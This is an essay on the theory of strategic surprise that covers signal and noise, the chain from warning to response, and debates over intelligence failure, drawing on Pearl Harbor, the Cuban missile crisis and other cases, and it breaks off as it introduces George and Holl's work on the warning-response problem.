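# Signals, noise and the gap between warning and response in the theory of strategic surprise

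## What strategic surprise is and how a warning reaches a decision

Strategic surprise occurs when an event overturns a government's main assumptions about a threat and the government is unprepared for it. The standard example is the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, which gave rise to the study of strategic surprise. Historians, political scientists and retired intelligence officers have since added many others, including the North Korean invasion of South Korea in 1950, the Egyptian and Syrian attack on Israel in 1973, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. After most such events, investigators found evidence of the danger in the government's own files. Much of the literature tries to explain why governments did not use that evidence to protect themselves in time. A version of the same question now arises over artificial intelligence, where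 there is no attacker and evidence of growing capability appears gradually and mostly in public.

### Surprise about the threat and surprise about the details

Richard Betts, an American scholar of surprise attack, defined strategic surprise as the victim's failure to appreciate "whether, when, where, or how the adversary will strike". The "or" makes the definition broad, because a mistake about any one of these counts as surprise. In the spring of 1944 the German command could see an enormous Allied force gathering in Britain and knew that it would cross the Channel, but the Germans were wrong about details, and Allied deception still achieved surprise on the day. Cynthia Grabo's *Warning Intelligence* (1987) uses the Normandy landings to show that tactical surprise can succeed against a defender who has had ample warning and is fully prepared.

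John-Michael Arnold's *Non-State-Led Strategic Surprise and U.S. Foreign Policy* sets a stricter test. Existing strategy must have made no allowance for the event, and the event must call the premises of that strategy into question and considerably affect the division of power in the international system or a large part of it. The test does not require an attacker, so it covers the Iranian revolution of 1979 and the economic crisis that began in 2008. A government that had warning and did nothing with it can also count as surprised. Arnold concedes that applying the test is partly subjective and possible only in retrospect.

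In 1983 the Israeli scholar Zvi Lanir sorted surprises by the depth of the error. In a situational surprise, a government gets a prediction wrong, for instance about timing or place, but its basic conceptions remain intact. In a fundamental surprise, its whole picture of the threat proves wrong. Shmuel Bar, a former senior officer in Israeli intelligence, restated the distinction from an intelligence service's point of view in *Intelligence and the "Unknown Unknown"* (2025). For Bar, a situational surprise comes from a known threat that seemed improbable at the time, and a fundamental one from a scenario that nobody had considered possible. The atomic bomb was a fundamental surprise for Japan's leaders, who knew of the technology but thought a weapon infeasible. Bar thinks the attacks of 11 September may have been another, because American intelligence had not listed hijacked airliners among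 the weapons to watch for. Israel had held exercises against that scenario, so the same event can be a fundamental surprise for one government and not for another.

According to Bar, an intelligence service recovers more easily from a situational surprise than from a fundamental one because it still has its linguists, sources and files on the enemy. After a fundamental surprise, it has to build these during the war.

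Bar and Lanir disagree about what kind of surprise the 1973 war was. Bar calls it situational, because Israeli intelligence watched the Egyptian and Syrian armies more closely than any others. Lanir called it fundamental and, as Shapira notes in *Early Warning Revisited*, thought the mistake went beyond timing or location. Bar classifies a surprise by whether the service was watching the right enemy, while Lanir considers whether the nation's beliefs about that enemy held up. Lanir's criterion seems better for judging how deep a surprise went, because a service can know an enemy's units by name and still be wrong about what the enemy is willing to do. Bar's own description of October 2023 as "a situational surprise in the guise of a fundamental surprise" suggests that his criterion does not easily fit that case.

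### From evidence to action

Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 study of Pearl Harbor gave the field two of its basic terms, signal and noise. A signal is evidence that points to a particular danger or to an adversary's real intention. Noise is evidence that is irrelevant or that points to something other than the danger that arrives. Even an accurate report is noise if it concerns a different dispute. Because whether evidence is signal or noise depends on what eventually happens, an analyst cannot separate the two with certainty beforehand.

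A signal is useful only once somebody acts on it, and several people have to do their part first. Johnathan Proctor (2024), in *The Warning Renaissance*, a review of the warning literature for the US National Intelligence University, describes a CIA model in which this sequence is a "fragile chain of warning". One can divide it into seven steps: collection, analysis, the decision to warn, delivery, belief, choice and action.

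Suppose a small island republic lies across a strait from a larger neighbour that claims it, and in March the neighbour starts moving landing craft to the port opposite. The republic's only patrol aircraft may be under repair that month, so nobody photographs the port. If there are photographs, an analyst may mistake the craft for part of the annual spring exercise. An analyst who reads them correctly may hold her report for a week to be more certain. When she sends it, it may reach the defence minister as the ninth paragraph of a long summary. The minister may read it and not believe it, because the neighbour made the same movements two years ago and then withdrew. Or he may believe it but decide against calling up the reserves, since a call-up is expensive and might provoke the landing he fears. Or he may call them up and find that they need four days to reach the coast, when the landing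 craft can cross in one night.

The republic loses its port in every version, and the versions look much alike from outside, so the same disaster can fit very different explanations.

Most of these breaks have occurred in real cases. Before the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, one group of American analysts studied the Soviet Union and Berlin while another studied Latin America. According to Grabo (2002), in *Anticipating Surprise*, they worked largely apart and for months missed the connection between Soviet behaviour over Berlin and events in Cuba. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, a decision analysis paper, treats the decision to warn as a problem in its own right. An analyst who has seen some signals in a fast-changing situation must either alert her principal now or wait until she knows more. Waiting leaves less time to respond. Warning too early risks a false alarm,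 a warning that no attack follows, and repeated false alarms make the next warning easier to dismiss. Hitler repeatedly postponed his attack on Western Europe in the winter of 1939–40, so a series of warnings that were valid when issued looked false, and neither the French nor the Dutch alerted their forces for the real attack in May.

Grabo takes it as an axiom that a warning does not exist until someone has conveyed it to the policymaker, who must also know that he has been warned. She had seen agencies search their old publications after a crisis, trying to prove they had reported well by finding ominous phrases that a busy official would never have read far enough to see.

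Belief depends partly on receptivity, a decision-maker's readiness to take a warning seriously and consider acting on it. A warning-response gap occurs when a warning arrives but timely action does not follow. Grabo's main example is the Chinese intervention in Korea. American forces first detected Chinese troops there in late October 1950. On 15 November the interagency committee responsible for judging enemy intentions gave what she considers a substantial, if not a loud, warning of major intervention. Nobody ordered a halt to the advance towards the Chinese border, and the major Chinese offensive began on 26 November. Even willing commanders can run out of time. Arnold points to American forces in the Philippines, who had nine hours' notice after the news from Pearl Harbor but still had their aircraft lined up wingtip to wingtip when Japanese pilots arrived.

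### Strategic and tactical warning

Strategic warning is notice that a kind of threat is growing, without the time, place or method. Tactical warning is notice of a specific event, with some of its time, place, method or perpetrator. These definitions follow Jack Davis's *Strategic Warning* (2003), written for the CIA's Sherman Kent Center. Older military usage depends more on timing. For Grabo, tactical warning means that the attack is under way or about to begin, and strategic warning is anything early enough to allow countermeasures. Proctor found so many conflicting definitions that he would phase out both terms.

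The distinction is still worth keeping, because the two kinds of warning call for different responses. Davis compares a government to a homeowner who cannot know when a burglar will come but can fit lights, better locks and an alarm, which deter some burglars and limit what the others take. The drawback is that the homeowner has to pay for these measures without being sure that a burglar will ever come. Notice of the exact night would be more useful, but no intelligence service can expect to get it every time. Davis also cites scholars who argue that a prepared government with no specific warning limits damage better than an unprepared one that receives such a warning.

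### Indications and warning

Warning became a specialised branch of intelligence only after 1945. Pearl Harbor had shown that a war could begin without a declaration, and the Berlin blockade of 1948–49 made that seem possible again. In about 1948 American agencies started listing the steps the Soviet Union might take before going to war. The North Korean attack of June 1950 still surprised most of them. Within weeks an interagency group, soon known as the Watch Committee, was meeting weekly to review the evidence, and it lasted 25 years. Grabo was a senior researcher there throughout, and in the early 1970s she wrote the classified textbook that later became *Anticipating Surprise*.

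The method she describes begins with indicators, which are observable developments chosen in advance as signs that a threat is becoming more likely. To compile a list, analysts ask what any state must do before it attacks (supply its forces, alert or move them, issue the order), then add what they know of the particular state's doctrine and its conduct in its last crisis. An early article, CIA's *Monitoring of War Indicators*, compared the accumulated experience to a body of "common law". Evidence that a listed step is happening is called an indication. Analysts enter each indication in a chronology under the date the event happened, which may be weeks before anyone reported it, so that measures begun at the same time appear together. They use the whole record to judge whether there is a threat the policymaker should hear about, and on most days there is none.

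Good indicators are hard to find. Proctor reports broad agreement that they should be timely, observable, valid, reliable, stable and unique. Uniqueness is probably the hardest to satisfy, since troops also move to a border for exercises or to put pressure on a neighbour. Grabo had modest hopes for indicator lists, and wrote that ticking off items has never produced warning and never will. Even a major crisis may involve only a small fraction of the items, and collectors will see fewer still. Timing can also mislead. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia on 20–21 August 1968 had been at the border since early May.

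The lists rest on an old way of analysing threats, which combines capability (what an adversary can do) with intention (what it means to do). A traditional military rule holds that intelligence officers should judge only capability, because a commander who prepares for what the enemy can do will not suffer from a wrong guess about its plans. Grabo accepts the rule for the battlefield but thinks it unworkable for a government, whose leaders will always want to know what the adversary is going to do. She also denies that capability is the easier of the two to judge. American analysts considerably overestimated Soviet missile strength in the 1950s, and Chinese deployments to Manchuria in late 1950 were probably at least double most estimates. She proposes treating a sudden and costly military buildup as the best single evidence of intention, since states seldom go to such expense without expecting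 to use the force. The rule is sensible, though she acknowledges that a state may also build up its forces to frighten an opponent into concessions.

Proctor points out that some dangers, such as financial shocks and slow social shifts, have no leader's intention behind them, and he finds the traditional formula insufficient for these.

### Why "intelligence failure" has no agreed meaning

After a surprise, politicians and journalists usually speak of an intelligence failure. Gary Gomez (2025), in *What We Mean When We Call Something an Intelligence Failure*, finds that the phrase has no agreed definition and is used in three ways. Some people mean that the intelligence services did not predict the event. Others apply it to leaders who had the intelligence and did not act on it. It can also cover the faults of a whole government, including its diplomats, armed forces and aviation regulators.

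Two of his cases show how much the choice of standard affects whether intelligence is judged a success. In 1962 American analysts estimated that the Soviet Union would not put missiles in Cuba, but they also advised continued surveillance, and American intelligence then found the missiles. In 1990 analysts correctly forecast that Yugoslavia would break up amid ethnic violence, but the forecast had no apparent effect on American policy. Cuba was the failure and Yugoslavia the success if the standard is accurate prediction, but the verdicts are nearly reversed if the standard is whether leaders acted on the intelligence they received.

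A disagreement about responsibility underlies the confusion over terms. Grabo holds that warning has failed if the necessary action does not follow, however brilliant the analysis. Gomez replies, in effect, that leaders are free to disregard what analysts tell them, and that an analyst who pushes harder comes close to advocating a policy. Davis used the months before 11 September 2001 as a test case. He concluded from the public record that intelligence officers gave strategic warning and that policy officials received and believed it, but that the government did not take commensurate protective measures. He left open whether to call that a success or a failure of warning. Identifying which step failed is more informative, and in his account it was one of the last two, choice or action.

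The cases scholars study are also a skewed sample. Grabo observes that successful warnings often go unnoticed, because it is hard to prove that a disaster would otherwise have happened. Anyone who builds a theory only on famous disasters may therefore mistake ordinary features of intelligence work for causes of failure.

In a foreword to Wohlstetter's book, quoted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018), Thomas Schelling attributed surprise to many causes: dangers that occur to no one, dangers that everyone assumes someone else is handling, procrastination, internal disagreement, people who wait to be sure, real novelty on the enemy's part and bad luck. Later writers have mostly emphasized a single cause, and they offer four competing explanations. In the first, noise, the true signals were present but were too ambiguous, and too mixed with misleading evidence, for anyone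 to pick them out beforehand. In the second, disbelief, leaders received the warning but either did not accept it or were unwilling to bear the consequences of acting on it. In the third, missing information, the government had only general warnings, and leaders would have acted on precise ones if anyone had collected them. In the fourth, avoidable error, the evidence was good enough, but particular people and institutions mishandled it.

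## Signals buried in noise: Wohlstetter on Pearl Harbor

The noise explanation comes from Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian at the RAND Corporation, an American defence research institute. For *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), she worked mainly from the 39 volumes of the congressional inquiry into the attack. CIA's *Book review of Pearl Harbor*, by L. B. Kirkpatrick, quotes the opening of her last chapter, which states that the United States had never had so complete an intelligence picture of an enemy. If so, a shortage of information cannot explain the surprise. She blamed "a plethora of irrelevant" material.

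Wohlstetter argues that no person or agency ever held all the signals at once, and that each signal, taken alone, had a sensible explanation that did not involve Hawaii. The people reading them already expected a Japanese attack elsewhere, and they had plenty of good evidence for it because that attack was also coming. An honest and capable officer could therefore interpret everything on his desk reasonably and still not think of Pearl Harbor. Later scholars dispute whether the signals would have been enough even if someone had put them together, since American codebreakers could not yet read the Japanese navy's main code.

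### The evidence of 1941

By the autumn of 1941 Japan had been at war in China for four years and had occupied French Indochina, and the United States had cut off Japan's supply of American oil. The two governments were negotiating in Washington. Admiral Husband Kimmel commanded the American Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor. Lieutenant General Walter Short commanded the Army forces in Hawaii, whose job was to protect the fleet in harbour. Their superiors in Washington were Admiral Harold Stark and General George Marshall.

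The best American source was MAGIC, the name for decrypted Japanese diplomatic messages. Wohlstetter described it again in *Cuba and Pearl Harbor* (1965), which the CIA reprinted for its trainees in *National Intelligence Estimates* (1967). With a decoding machine, Americans could generally read a message before the Japanese diplomat it was meant for. In November they learned that Tokyo had given its negotiators a deadline, first the 25th and then the 29th, after which events would take their own course. But Tokyo did not tell its ambassadors about the Hawaiian attack, so the messages did not contain the attack plan, and the deadline was at least as consistent with an invasion of Malaya or the Dutch East Indies.

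Only a few senior people in Washington saw the decrypts, and only briefly. Nobody had time to reread the series, and each reader assumed that the others were drawing the same conclusions. Kimmel and Short did not receive the decrypts. The longest delay in the congressional record between intercepting a message and translating it was 54 days.

On 24 September Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to divide Pearl Harbor into five areas, report which warships lay in each, and note any that were moored side by side. In hindsight, the request is hard to read as anything but preparation for bombing. An Army station in Hawaii intercepted it but could not decode it, and translators in Washington finished with it on 9 October. Colonel Rufus Bratton, who ran the Far Eastern section of Army intelligence, thought it showed unusual interest in the harbour. Naval officers thought the grid might be a way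 to shorten the consul's reports, an aid to sabotage, or another example of Japanese interest in detail. Tokyo was also asking its consuls about ships at Manila, Panama and the ports of the American west coast.

Nobody sent the request to Kimmel or Short. It fits the noise explanation least well of all the items, because it concerned ships at anchor, while the inquiries about other ports mostly concerned ships coming and going.

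By 27 November the talks had nearly collapsed, and Washington alerted both commanders. Stark told Kimmel to treat his dispatch as a "war warning" and to expect a Japanese move within days. He named the targets as the Philippines, Thailand, the Kra Peninsula north of Malaya, and possibly Borneo. The Army was less direct with Short. It warned him that hostile action was possible at any moment, but told him to let Japan commit the first overt act and to take whatever measures he thought necessary without alarming civilians. Wohlstetter notes in her 1965 article that critics have often called such orders "do-don't".

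Short concluded that the danger was sabotage. He had his aircraft parked close together so that a few guards could watch them, and reported to Washington that he had alerted his command against saboteurs. Nobody there told him that this was not enough. Kimmel assumed that the Army was on full alert against air attack, and Short assumed that the Navy was flying long-range patrols.

RANE's *Pearl Harbor an Intelligence Failure That Lives in Infamy* (2016) recounts that in the first days of December the codebreakers read orders from Tokyo to its diplomatic posts to destroy all sensitive materials. The Navy passed the news to Kimmel on 3 December. The orders were strong evidence that war was near, but they did little to show where it would start. A government about to invade British and Dutch colonies would expect its embassies to lose their immunity, and would burn its codes whether or not it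 also meant to bomb Hawaii. Kimmel noticed that Tokyo had ordered the destruction of most of the codes but not all of them, and he did not tell Short about the orders. Short's staff heard separately, on 6 December, that the consulate in Honolulu was burning papers, but they did not change the alert.

Meanwhile the Navy had lost the Japanese carriers. Its radio listeners could not read Japanese naval messages, but they could follow ships by their call signs, the identifiers sent by radio operators. The Japanese changed all the call signs on 1 November and again on 1 December. Re-identifying the ships usually took weeks, and the listeners had not finished by the 7th. On 2 December Kimmel's intelligence officer, Edwin Layton, admitted he did not know where the main carriers were, and Kimmel asked whether they could be rounding Diamond Head, just outside Honolulu, without Layton knowing. Layton's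 best guess was Japanese home waters, where carriers had been during earlier radio silences.

In *Pearl Harbor Revisited*, a history for the National Security Agency, Frederick Parker (2013) offers another reason why the silence alarmed so few people. He writes that commanders had little training in this kind of intelligence and distrusted it. In the second half of 1941 they treated it as "more an elaborate rumor than trustworthy source material".

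The last signals arrived on the morning of 7 December, hours before the attack, when codebreakers found an instruction to the Japanese ambassador to deliver his government's final note at exactly 1 p.m. in Washington, which was 7.30 a.m. in Hawaii. Bratton saw that the hour might matter, and Marshall wrote one more alert. A radio blackout had cut the Army's link to Honolulu, so the communications officer, Colonel French, sent the alert by commercial wire instead of recommending the scrambler telephone, and Short received it after the raid.

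At about 6.45 in Hawaii the destroyer *Ward* attacked and sank a small submarine near the harbour entrance, and her captain reported it by radio. Kimmel's staff had checked seven submarine reports in the previous week and found them all false. Officers asked for confirmation of this one and were still waiting for it when the first bombs fell, shortly before eight.

Just after seven, two privates at an Army radar station on the north coast of Oahu picked up a large formation of aircraft more than 130 miles away. They telephoned the Army's information centre. The lieutenant on duty knew that American bombers were due from California that morning, on roughly the same bearing, and told the privates not to worry. He and the naval officers discussing the submarine did not know of each other's reports, and Layton, who knew that the carriers were missing, had heard of neither.

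### Where the noise came from

Much of the competing evidence concerned places other than Pearl Harbor. History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter* lists Siberia, the Panama Canal and the Philippines among the targets that American intelligence had reason to consider. Siberia seemed especially likely after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, since Japan could have attacked the Soviets from the east. Reports from Europe and the Atlantic also took up the same officials' time.

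Southeast Asia is the most interesting of these distractions because the evidence of an attack there was correct. Japan attacked Malaya, Hong Kong and the Philippines within hours of Pearl Harbor, and Americans had watched the preparations. A report of troopships heading south was a signal of that offensive but noise to anyone looking for signs of an attack on Pearl Harbor. Apart from the harbour grid, the southern offensive also explained almost all the other evidence, including the deadline, the burning of codes and even the silent carriers, which could have been waiting at home to protect the offensive.

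Earlier alerts had also come to nothing. Kirkpatrick's CIA review lists three, on 17 June, 25 July and 16 October, and dates them all to 1941, but the first was in 1940. Marshall had ordered the Army in Hawaii to prepare for a raid from across the Pacific, the kind of attack Japan later made. The garrison stood ready for weeks, but no raid came. By late 1941 Stark had decided against sending Kimmel further warnings about Japan, and he used the phrase "cry wolf" to explain why.

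Wohlstetter's 1965 article describes how Japan deliberately added noise. Its commanders gave shore leave to many sailors, reinforced the northern border of Manchuria as if to march on Siberia, and issued false war plans to their own officers, replacing them with the real ones only days before the attack. Two technical advances also came too late for American intelligence to report them. Japanese engineers put fins on torpedoes so that aircraft could use them in the shallow water of Pearl Harbor, which American officers thought impossible because they could not do it themselves. The engineers also extended the Zero fighter's combat radius to 500 miles, which put the Philippines within range of Zeros based on Formosa.

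Americans also created obstacles of their own. The officials who guarded MAGIC from the Japanese also kept it from people who could have used it. Wohlstetter considered the rivalry between the Navy's War Plans division and Naval Intelligence the most glaring of its kind. Intelligence also received little money from Congress and little respect from officers. On 17 October the Navy sent all trans-Pacific shipping far to the south, through the Torres Strait between New Guinea and Australia, to avoid incidents with Japan. This kept merchant ships safe but left no freighters in the northern waters to sight the Japanese fleet.

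Secrecy and rivalry kept true signals apart from one another, which is a different problem from noise in the strict sense. Wohlstetter's metaphor covers both, but a government can fairly easily change who receives intelligence reports, while it cannot make an enemy's movements unambiguous. The disaster therefore looks much more avoidable if one attributes it mainly to secrecy and rivalry rather than to noise.

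Wohlstetter's deepest point is that a report becomes a signal only when somebody connects it with a danger he has in mind, and that people most readily notice what fits the danger they already expect. She compared this to a familiar problem in the philosophy of science. Any observation depends on many other beliefs, so a person can nearly always reconcile an awkward fact with his theory by changing one of them. Analysts who believed that the Japanese carriers stayed in home waters during a crisis could take the carriers' radio silence as a sign that they were there.

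American beliefs about Japan were an important part of this. Sherman Miles, the head of Army intelligence in 1941, wrote in 1948 that his staff had judged the Japanese army by its four years of war against poorly equipped Chinese forces and had given it a low rating, which he called "wholly false" (excerpted in Longreads' *From 1948*). A. R. Northridge, who had lived in China under Japanese occupation, wrote in *Pearl Harbor*, an article for the CIA's journal, that foreign attachés watching the same war were greatly impressed by Japanese generalship and air power. In the United States, people commonly believed that the Japanese could only copy Western machines and that their eyesight was too poor for flying. If Northridge is right, the war in China was good evidence of Japan's military ability, and Miles's staff misread it.

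In his foreword, the economist Thomas Schelling argued that the government had been watching closely for the wrong dangers. "Rarely has a government been more expectant", he wrote in the passages that SKMurphy reprints. He blamed strategic analysis more than warning, and called the underlying danger a "poverty of expectations", a routine preoccupation with a few familiar dangers. In his account, this preoccupation sustains itself because a possibility that nobody has examined looks strange, what looks strange seems improbable, and what seems improbable does not get examined. Planners thought of the fleet in Hawaii as a deterrent and overlooked how good a target it made.

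Some American officials had nevertheless imagined such an attack. In January 1941 the American ambassador in Tokyo, Joseph Grew, passed on a rumour that Japan would strike Pearl Harbor if war came, and Naval Intelligence forwarded it to Kimmel with the comment that it did not believe it. In March the Army and Navy air commanders in Hawaii described a dawn raid from carriers in a joint estimate as the most likely and most dangerous form of air attack. But this possibility did not influence how officers read the day's reports in late November, and Schelling's phrase is accurate only in that sense.

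Northridge recounts that on the evening of 5 December an American professor with no access to secrets told an audience that Japan would probably attack that weekend, with a diversionary raid on Hawaii. He had lived in East Asia and relied on the newspapers. That same weekend a panel of prominent officials, journalists and area experts agreed that the country had little or no chance of being drawn into a Pacific war. The professor's success suggests that expectations mattered more than secret information. It is weaker evidence that the attack was foreseeable, because one of many public guesses was likely to be right, and people remember the one that was.

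### Hindsight and the theory that Washington knew

Wohlstetter compared anyone who studies Pearl Harbor to someone who reads the last page of a detective story first and then easily picks out the clues. She thought most histories of the attack preserve the signals but lose much of the confusion around them. The hardest thing to recover is the frame of mind of people who expected something else, and without it a past surprise seems explicable only as stupidity or crime. She therefore restored the confusion in her own account. According to the contents list published with her *Preface*, the chapter on noise in Honolulu takes up about a hundred pages of the book, and the chapter on signals there about two-thirds as many.

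The theory that Roosevelt knew of the attack and allowed it draws on the same hindsight. In 1947 the journalist George Morgenstern portrayed the raid as the President's plot to bring the country into the war. A National Park Service study accepts that the attack solved many of Roosevelt's political problems, but finds no evidence that he sought it and calls it an unjustified leap to infer that he did. A plot would also not explain why Washington warned Hawaii on 27 November, sent word of the code-burning on 3 December and tried to send another alert on the morning of the attack. Roosevelt regarded Germany as the greater danger and was trying to put off a war in the Pacific. Even if he had wanted Japan to strike first, an alert fleet that fought off the raid would have given him the same reason for war without the loss of the battleships. Poor distribution and preoccupation with Southeast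 Asia are enough to explain the messages that never reached Kimmel, without assuming that anyone meant harm.

Wohlstetter found plenty of organisational ineptitude, but she held that the uncertainties would have remained under better management. The New York Sun's *Roberta Wohlstetter, 94, Defense Analyst* gives only the first part of her view when it credits her with showing that the cause was ineptitude and not conspiracy. Schelling called the failure "a supremely ordinary blunder".

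### The comparison with Cuba

After the Cuban missile crisis, critics accused President Kennedy, too, of withholding what he knew. The United States had come out of it well, which suggests that such charges do not depend on failure. On 14 October 1962, an American U-2 reconnaissance aircraft photographed Soviet medium-range missile sites in western Cuba, two weeks before the missiles became fully operational. In her 1965 article, Wohlstetter compares the preceding months with those before Pearl Harbor and finds them uncomfortably similar.

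Again there was plenty of information, from ship surveillance, U-2 flights, agents, refugees and Fidel Castro's long speeches, but most of it was ambiguous. Refugees had been reporting missiles for a year and a half, and whenever analysts checked, they found anti-aircraft missiles or nothing at all. Witnesses had usually looked out through closed shutters at night and seen a long object pass. The object could have been an anti-aircraft missile 30 feet long, the body of a ballistic missile nearly 60 feet long, or a fuel tank.

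Expectations also affected how analysts interpreted the evidence. An essay from the Hoover Institution quotes an American estimate that Soviet bases in Cuba were "unlikely for some time to come", because their value to Moscow would not outweigh the risk. The Soviet Union had never put such missiles even in its European satellites. That summer naval observers saw large-hatched Soviet freighters riding high in the water on their way to Cuba, as ships do when they carry bulky, light cargo such as missiles. Shipping analysts knew that the vessels had been built for the timber trade and that Moscow was short of ships. They reasonably concluded that it was using what it could spare, so the estimate did not change.

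One senior official, CIA head John McCone, did guess correctly. He reasoned that the Soviets would not install anti-aircraft missiles in Cuba unless they had something there to protect. In another article in the CIA volume, Fred Greene replies that Moscow had supplied the same anti-aircraft missiles to Indonesia and Iraq, and had promised them to India, without sending ballistic missiles to follow. McCone's rule happened to give the right answer in Cuba, but as a general method it would have produced a string of false alarms.

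After a flight on 5 September showed nothing at San Cristobal, where the missiles later turned up, no aircraft photographed the area again for 39 days. The authorities cancelled one flight on 10 September, perhaps because China had shot down a U-2 the day before, and clouds spoiled another on the 17th. American planners had also assumed that Soviet crews would build about as fast as American ones, but the Soviet crews were faster. The amount of visible equipment grew by half between two sets of photographs taken less than 24 hours apart.

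The outcome was different because the United States could check its suspicions from the air. From 18 September, General Joseph Carroll, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, suspected that there was a missile site in one area. He had only three or four pieces of evidence, picked from thousands of reports, and similar suspicions about other places had proved wrong. He did not have to persuade the President with this evidence. He asked for the area to be added to the list for the next flight, and the photographs settled the question. Greene adds that Kennedy could show the photographs to other governments and the public as evidence, which he could not have done with a refugee's report.

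Kimmel had a partial equivalent in his patrol aircraft, but too few to search every direction each day, and he had no reason to favour the north. Photographs would not have helped in 1962 either if nobody had suspected San Cristobal. In both years somebody first had to suspect a particular place, and Carroll did so with little time to spare. The Americans also had an advantage in Cuba that was unconnected with intelligence, because missiles under construction stay where they are and their owner can remove them. A carrier force at sea is hard to find, and once its aircraft have dropped their bombs there is nothing left to negotiate. Wohlstetter recognised this limit, and wrote that warning of a nuclear raid would be much harder to get than warning of the 1941 attack had been.

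### Planning without certainty

Her practical advice assumes that ambiguity will not go away. "No magic, in code or otherwise, will provide certainty", she wrote at the end of the book, so plans have to work without it. In 1965 she added that the problem of warning cannot be separated from the problem of decision. If a government has only drastic responses, it will wait for proof before using one, and the proof will probably come too late. It should prepare a range of smaller responses in advance and match them to how much it knows.

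Kennedy's government could do this in 1962 partly because it had already worked out graded steps for a crisis over Berlin. It gathered forces in Florida, announced a naval quarantine of Cuba and boarded a single Lebanese freighter under Soviet charter. Each step showed resolve while keeping contact with Soviet forces to a minimum, and none committed the United States to the next.

Short's alert against saboteurs suited one reading of an ambiguous warning but made things worse under another, since aircraft parked together are easier to guard but also easier to bomb. He and Kimmel could have taken modest measures that made sense under several readings, such as dispersing the aircraft, keeping the radar stations manned for longer each day and flying patrols over at least part of the northern approach.

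In his CIA review, Kirkpatrick praises the book but does not share its pessimism. He thought the postwar US intelligence system had largely removed the weaknesses Wohlstetter describes, above all the lack of any body that put all the evidence together. The Cuban case partly supports him, because Carroll's agency connected scattered reports and got an aircraft over the site. It also supports Wohlstetter, because analysts in the same system had all the benefits of central analysis and still judged beforehand that the missiles would not come.

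Her own proposal works best when a government can maintain its precautions for as long as the danger lasts. In October 1962 the Americans knew what they were facing and needed precautions for about two weeks. Kimmel would have had to start on 27 November, using crews and aircraft he was saving for the opening offensive of the war, and nobody could have told him when to stop.

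## Leaders who are warned and do not act

Kimmel and Short never received a warning that named Hawaii as the target, so we cannot know how they would have responded to one. Before other surprise attacks, leaders did hear roughly what was coming and carried on as before. Stalin had abundant warning of the German invasion of June 1941, but he believed he could avert it by avoiding defensive measures that might provoke Hitler. In *Surprise Attack*, Betts (1982) concludes from this and several other mid-twentieth-century attacks that surprise usually results from political leaders' disbelief, and that intelligence services generally do warn. He includes Pearl Harbor among his cases, which puts him at odds with Wohlstetter, who thought an attentive reader of the same evidence could reasonably have failed to foresee the attack.

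### Betts on why failure is inevitable

Betts had first made the argument in *Analysis, War, and Decision: Why Intelligence Failures Are Inevitable* (1978). The United States had recently lost the Vietnam War, Congress had just investigated the intelligence agencies, and most reformers wanted to reorganise them. Betts thought the agencies were less to blame than the officials they served. An essay on E-International Relations quotes him as saying that collectors of information seldom make the crucial mistakes, professional analysts make them occasionally, and "the decision makers who consume the products of intelligence services" make them most often.

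He sees three obstacles to accurate analysis that no reorganisation can remove. The first is ambiguous evidence. There may be too little of it, or so much that it conflicts, and where it does not settle a question, both analysts and leaders rely on intuition. The second is ambivalent judgment, because an analyst who sees the ambiguity clearly will hedge, and a leader can then choose the part of the report that suits him. The third is the decay of reforms. Procedures that a government adopts after a disaster take time and money every week, and busy officials stop following them when they see no practical benefit.

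Betts drew on the Vietnam War for examples of leaders who heard good advice and did not take it. CIA analysts were criticising the results of American bombing in the region even before the Tonkin Gulf incident of August 1964, which President Johnson used to widen the war. That October George Ball, a senior State Department official, wrote a long memorandum against escalation, and Johnson rejected it. The CIA also produced some more hopeful papers, so Johnson had a choice of estimates. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, drew his attention directly to one of the hopeful papers, dated 28 June 1965.

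Betts finds that each of the usual remedies causes its own problems. If analysts assume the worst about every threat, the precautions become ruinously expensive and leaders grow numb to the warnings. A devil's advocate, someone assigned to argue against the consensus, is easy to ignore because everyone knows he has to disagree. If rival agencies argue in front of the leader, a non-expert has to judge between experts, and he can pick the one he already agreed with. Leaders also have little time for any of this. Betts recalled that even as a very junior member of the National Security Council staff, he could never read all the analyses relevant to his work.

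The lessons of different failures can also contradict each other. A Senate committee found that American officials misjudged the Cyprus crisis of 1974 partly because they preferred the latest raw reports to finished analysis, whereas the failure to anticipate the Middle East war of October 1973 came largely from trusting finished analysis and disregarding raw reports. After that war, critics proposed six reforms to Israeli intelligence. Betts observed that the United States already had an equivalent of each one and had still failed to anticipate the war.

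Betts calls intelligence failures inevitable in the sense that he expects some over a long enough period, whatever a government does. He does not claim that any particular surprise was bound to happen, and he allows that small reforms can make failures rarer. He still held this view three decades later in *Enemies of Intelligence*, where he recommended incremental changes and warned that ambitious ones might do more harm than good (Federation of American Scientists, 2007). Wirtz (2024), in *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?*, draws a paradox from Betts's work: accurate signals will always be somewhere in the system before a major failure, and the failures will happen anyway.

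No run of successes could refute a claim of that kind, because another failure could always follow. The claim that leaders are more often at fault than analysts is easier to test. Betts repeated it in 2007: "Failures occur more often at the consuming than the producing end of intelligence" (quoted in Dujmovic's 2007 review of *Enemies of Intelligence* for the CIA's journal). But it is a judgment about well-known cases, and in several of them scholars disagree about what the leaders had heard.

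In 1980 Betts criticized how his fellow scholars studied surprise attacks, which had begun most major wars since 1939. They kept asking how governments could collect better warning, he argued, when the harder problem was getting leaders to respond to the ample warning they had. He also criticized them for treating surprise as all or nothing. In November 1950, American commanders knew that Chinese soldiers were in Korea but were wrong about how many there were and what they would do, so they were only partly surprised. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) makes the same criticism and offers a typology of warning outcomes ranging from full success to complete failure.

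His other objection was that scholars built general theories out of single cases. The abstract of *The study of surprise attacks* similarly reports a great many works on Pearl Harbor or Korea but rather little theory to connect them. This matters for the dispute over noise because someone who studies only Pearl Harbor cannot find out whether leaders act on clear warnings.

### The cost of believing a warning

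Betts says that leaders disbelieve warnings, but their disbelief needs explaining. The fullest explanation is in *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy* (1997), by Alexander George, a political scientist who studied deterrence and crises, and Jane Holl, who directed a Carnegie commission on preventing deadly conflict. George and Holl start from the one point on which specialists in preventing wars agree, that early warning is essential, and ask why governments so often fail to act on it.

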